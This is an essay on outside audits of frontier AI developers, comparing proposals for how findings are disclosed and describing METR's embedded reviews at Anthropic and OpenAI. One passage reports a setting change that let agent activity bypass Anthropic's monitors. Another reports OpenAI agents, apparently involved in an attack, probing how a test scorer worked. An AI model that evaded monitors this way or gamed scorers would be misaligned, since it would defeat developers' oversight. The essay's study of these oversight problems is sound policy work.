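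Timing is another weakness. A developer publishes its summary when it releases a model, but an auditor who works annually may not examine it until months later, when the developer may have already replaced the model.

### Who should publish the findings

Illinois's compromise of a summary and a redacted report is one of several possibilities. Homewood and colleagues set out four for compliance reviews: the company can disclose nothing, state that a review took place, publish a summary of it, or publish a detailed report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider the same four for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The two papers come to different conclusions:

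| | Compliance reviews (Homewood and colleagues) | Embedded assessments (Charnock and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed public disclosure | From a bare acknowledgement to a summary report, depending on the company's ambition | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who gets more detail | Selected customers, industry bodies and government bodies, in confidence | Everyone, apart from redacted material |
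| Who writes the public report | Possibly the reviewer, to reduce bias | The evaluator, who keeps editorial control |
| Redactions | The company may remove confidential information | Only narrow categories, and the evaluator explains whether the removals affect the conclusions |

Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that readers may suspect "cherry-picking" in a summary report. An outside review could solve this problem, but publishing only a summary of the review recreates it unless the reviewer writes the summary. Their more modest options may nonetheless have been realistic in 2025, when they were trying to persuade companies to accept voluntary reviews at all.

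Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates. They warn that developers could use the clause to hide bad results, and they want guarantees that developers can't block publication. An exit clause would still be better than complete secrecy, because readers would know that findings existed and could treat the missing report as a warning, although a developer might have blocked it for security reasons.

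Both papers mention another selection problem with voluntary reviews. A company that decides when to invite reviewers can wait until it expects a good result. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives staff time to prepare, so Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be present continuously.

### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, carried out the first two embedded assessments in 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe what it could see and publish:

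| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | One METR employee for three weeks | METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for six days on site |
| Subject | Part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company | How OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face |
| Main limit on access | The review covered only some of the monitoring systems | Reviewers couldn't query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data |
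| Control of publication | METR could publish its wider risk report without the company's approval | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms |

The Anthropic review shows how much an outsider can find with enough access. Anthropic monitored only activity labelled as coming from its coding tool, Claude Code. METR found that changing one setting altered the label, so an agent's activity could bypass the monitors entirely. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

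The reviewers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they returned twice to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them and to address limitations in early versions of their report. They also asked for a more comprehensive set of transcripts (records of what the agents did). There was too much material for people to read, so the reviewers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They concluded that one of the main things driving the models was an interest in "understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test.

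The need for more transcripts illustrates why an auditor of a summary should not rely on documents the company has chosen. If the reviewers had accepted the first set of transcripts, they would have based their conclusions on OpenAI's selection, even if OpenAI chose in good faith.

Publication was a weak point in both cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which includes findings from Anthropic and draws on nonpublic information from Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that it leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. The OpenAI report describes how significant its redactions are, which helps readers judge the rest, but OpenAI had very broad power to make them. Nothing in Charnock and colleagues' account suggests that OpenAI used this power to remove embarrassing findings, but readers have to rely on METR to tell them if it did.

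METR tested a monitoring system in one review and investigated an incident in the other. It did not set out to audit a public summary by comparing a system card with the developer's complete test results, but its access would be close to what such an audit requires.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised them access similar to an employee's. Amodei's proposal would let a company redact material that is legally privileged, commercially sensitive, confidential to third parties or a security risk, but not remove findings because they are unfavourable. This would give evaluators more protection than METR had at OpenAI, provided that someone outside the company can settle disputes about what is commercially sensitive.

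### Whether staff can speak to the auditor

An employee who ran a test may be the only person who can tell an auditor that it is missing from the records. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain financially if the company releases its model. They suggest interviewing employees privately, letting them report anonymously and explaining clearly what they may tell the auditor.

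Illinois protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, the state's emergency management agency, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The list doesn't include the auditor. Other whistleblower laws might protect an employee who tells the auditor about an omitted test, but the employee would have clearer protection if they told the state.

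Charnock and colleagues recommend that the agreement between a developer and its evaluators preserve any legal right to report wrongdoing. They also recommend letting evaluators take serious, unresolved concerns to the company's board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. An auditor who found a misleading summary could then raise the problem before the next report was due.

### Objections to outside audits

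Developers' most serious concern is security. An auditor with full access could leak confidential information or become a target for people who want to steal it. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by making auditors work on site with company laptops, recording which files they open and checking what they take away. Illinois allows developers to impose such conditions, including limits on taking notes. If these conditions are too strict, they could prevent an auditor from keeping the evidence for an unfavourable finding.

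Audits also cost money and take engineers' and lawyers' time. This objection is stronger for small companies, but Illinois requires audits only of companies with revenue above $500 million. Checking a summary against existing records should cost less than repeating the tests, since the auditor wouldn't need to build new tests or pay for the computing power to run them.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of potential reviewer and find that none has everything a compliance review needs. The four largest accounting firms know how to trace a claim to a record and protect confidential material, but they have little experience of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The paper, whose authors include a METR researcher, suggests that the two work together. This would suit an audit of a summary, because accountants could look for missing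 tests and evaluators could judge whether the omissions mattered. It would not create more evaluators, though, and they already have to choose between audits, research and testing new models before release.

Gujarat's reforms most clearly reduced auditors' dependence on their clients. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, but both measures are difficult when so few people are qualified. Paying auditors from a central fund would not require more evaluators. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for administering its law, so legislators could extend the charge to auditors' fees and let the state assign the auditors. With few qualified firms, assignment might not be very random, but a developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unfavourable report.

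A clean audit can also reassure people too much. Homewood and colleagues point out that some safety frameworks are so vague that almost any behaviour would comply, which would reduce a review to box-ticking. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor would first have had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards requirement depended on the model's autonomy. Whether a summary leaves out a test is a more factual question, but confirming that the summary is complete does not show that the tests were good.

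Developers may also worry that an audit will create evidence against them. After Capital One's data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues note that while embedded assessments remain voluntary, companies that agree to them take on a risk that others avoid by refusing. Some New York employers paid for hiring audits and then declined to post them, perhaps partly for fear of lawsuits. Requiring audits by law removes the advantage of refusing one, but it also gives developers a stronger reason to avoid putting damaging results in writing before the auditor arrives.
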